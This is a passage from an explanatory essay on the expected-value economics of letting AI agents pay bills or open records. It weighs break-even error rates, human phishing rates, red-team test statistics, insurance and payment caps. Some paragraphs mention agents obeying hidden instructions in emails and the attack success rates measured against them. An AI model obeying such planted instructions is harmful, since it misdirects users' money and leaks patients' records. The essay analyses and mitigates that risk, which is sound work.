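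Victims of these payment scams got back 61% of the money, through refunds from their banks or recovery from the criminal's account. A customer who could count on that would lose $780 of the $2,000 and break even at a risk of about 1 in 310. But a refund only shifts the loss from the customer to the bank, so the break-even risk for customers and banks combined stays closer to 1 in 800.

The average loss from a breach is much higher than the typical loss. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed about 38,000 US cyber insurance claims that led to a payment. Half involved losses above $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000 and 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Verizon prefers the median because a few huge losses distort an average. The median describes a typical breach, but an expected loss has to include the huge ones. Even if every loss were counted at the minimum for its range ($0 for the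 lower half), the average would be about $227,000, and more than half of that would come from the top 2.5% of claims.

Verizon withholds the average but says it is in the seven figures. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the global average at $4.99 million. The break-even probability would be about 1 in 33,000 using Verizon's median and 1 in 2 million using IBM's average. An institution that used the median would therefore accept a probability about 60 times as high.

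### How often people make the same mistakes

People also pay forged bills and forget real ones, so only the risk that delegation adds should count against the agent. If a person would misdirect one payment in 2,000, an agent could misdirect about one in 570 and still break even with the person, given the $2.50 of saved time.

For forged bills, the human rate seems to be much lower than that. UK Finance's figures for 2025 include about 18,700 consumer cases in which criminals redirected an invoice or posed as an organisation other than the police or a bank. If each of Britain's roughly 28 million households paid just one bill a month by hand, there would be about one such case for every 18,000 bills. Many victims never tell their bank, some of these cases had nothing to do with bills, and the figures leave out mistakes such as mistyped account numbers. Taken at face value, though, this baseline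 would raise the agent's limit only from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 770.

Forgotten bills make a bigger difference. The household that paid one bill in 25 late, with a $30 fee each time, lost an average of $1.20 per bill. An agent that always paid on time would save that $1.20 as well as the $2.50, which would move its limit to about 1 in 540. The $1.20 doesn't count as a saving from the agent if a direct debit would also have prevented the late fees.

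People are much easier to fool when they only have to click a link. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten kinds of simulated phishing email to more than 19,500 hospital staff over eight months. SC Media UK's *Awareness Training Shows Common Failures* reports that 56% of the staff clicked at least one malicious link. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* gives failure rates ranging from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Training people who clicked lowered the failure rate by only 1.7% on average.

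Ordinary company tests give lower figures. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated emails. At that rate, about 13% of people who received ten emails would click at least once.

A click is only the first step towards a loss, so these click rates aren't comparable with the attack success rates for agents, which count completed harmful actions. The click rates do show that a hospital without agents already has a considerable risk of a breach. An agent reduces that risk only if it makes staff less exposed. If the staff keep their own email accounts, the agent adds the risk that it might obey a hidden instruction to the existing risk that someone might click.

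### Where expected value misleads

Automation can have a positive net value and still be a bad deal for someone who couldn't cope with the loss. Suppose a person has $2,500 in savings and would find every halving of them equally painful. For that person, a $2,000 loss is about twice as bad as the formula assumes, and the break-even probability falls from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 1,600. Businesses have the same problem. In Verizon's data, the worst 2.5% of claims cost small and medium-sized firms more than 7% of a year's revenue, which could exceed their profit. Xu and colleagues therefore add a charge for the worst 5% of outcomes to their insurance premiums.

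Insurers face the same problem when a fault hits many customers at once, and Xu and colleagues show mathematically that adding customers doesn't remove this risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, which limits how far an insurer can spread its risk.

Adding everyone's gains and losses together also hides who gains and who loses. The institution that breaks even with one breach every four years keeps the time it saves, while the patients whose records leak never agreed to the trade-off. Insurance claims record the organisation's losses, so they understate the harm to patients, which is hard to price when a diagnosis leaks.

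The formula treats the probability of a loss as fixed, but attackers can change it. Dameff (2025), in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, summed up the hospital experiment by saying that "whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate". If one forged bill in 800 earned a criminal $2,000, each bill sent would bring in $2.50 on average, far more than an email costs to send. Criminals would send more of them and improve the wording, so an agent that broke even at first might stop doing so within days.

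Nobody has yet measured most of these probabilities in real use. Xu and colleagues point out that insurers have no completed claim histories for AI agents. Testing can fill part of the gap, but confirming that failures are rare takes many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains that after n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming that failure rates are below the three break-even rates in the table would therefore take about 60, 2,400 and 1.2 million tests without a failure. A household with ten bills a month would need 20 years to complete 2,400, and the developer would replace the model many times before then.

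Smaller tests provide little evidence about failures this rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that might fail once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the worse one a 44% chance after 520 tests without a failure. Skilled attacks can be far more informative than ordinary tests. In Kaur's hypothetical, one attempt at an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary tests. Both kinds of test have to resemble the conditions the agent will meet, and Summer Yue's small test inbox did not.

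### What caps and reversibility change

Because these probabilities are so uncertain, it is often easier to reduce the size of the loss. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $200 a month, a misdirected payment can cost at most $200, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 800 to 1 in 80. The customer can confirm the cap in the bank's settings without knowing how often the agent fails.

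Being able to reverse a payment has a similar effect. Suppose the bank holds payments to new accounts for a day, and the customer notices and cancels three-quarters of the wrong ones. The average loss from a $2,000 error falls to $500, so automating the payment breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 200. With the $200 cap as well, the average loss falls to $50, and the break-even rate is 1 in 20, the same as for arranging a meeting. Xu and colleagues include reversibility in their risk score by multiplying the other factors by how irreversible an action is, so an action that someone can fully undo adds nothing to the score. Of the factors they tried removing, this one mattered most to how well the score ranked risks.

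Evidence from real payments is similar. Britain's capped variable recurring payments have less fraud than single immediate payments, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026). The caps may not fully explain the difference, because people have mostly used these payments to move money between their own accounts.

A single cap can also cover many kinds of action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes software that prices the risk of each action before the agent takes it and deducts that price from a fixed budget. This would stop an agent from building up a large risk through many small actions, but the prices would still depend on probabilities that nobody has measured.

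Institutions can reduce the loss from a breach by limiting how many records an agent can open. Suppose a breach of 100,000 records costs $1 million, and the agent can open only 100 of them. If the loss were proportional to the number of records, it would fall to $1,000, and the time saved would equal the expected loss at a breach probability of 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 400,000. The real loss would be higher, since lawyers and investigators cost money however few records leak. The limit would still protect the other 99,900 people, but not the 100 whose records leaked.
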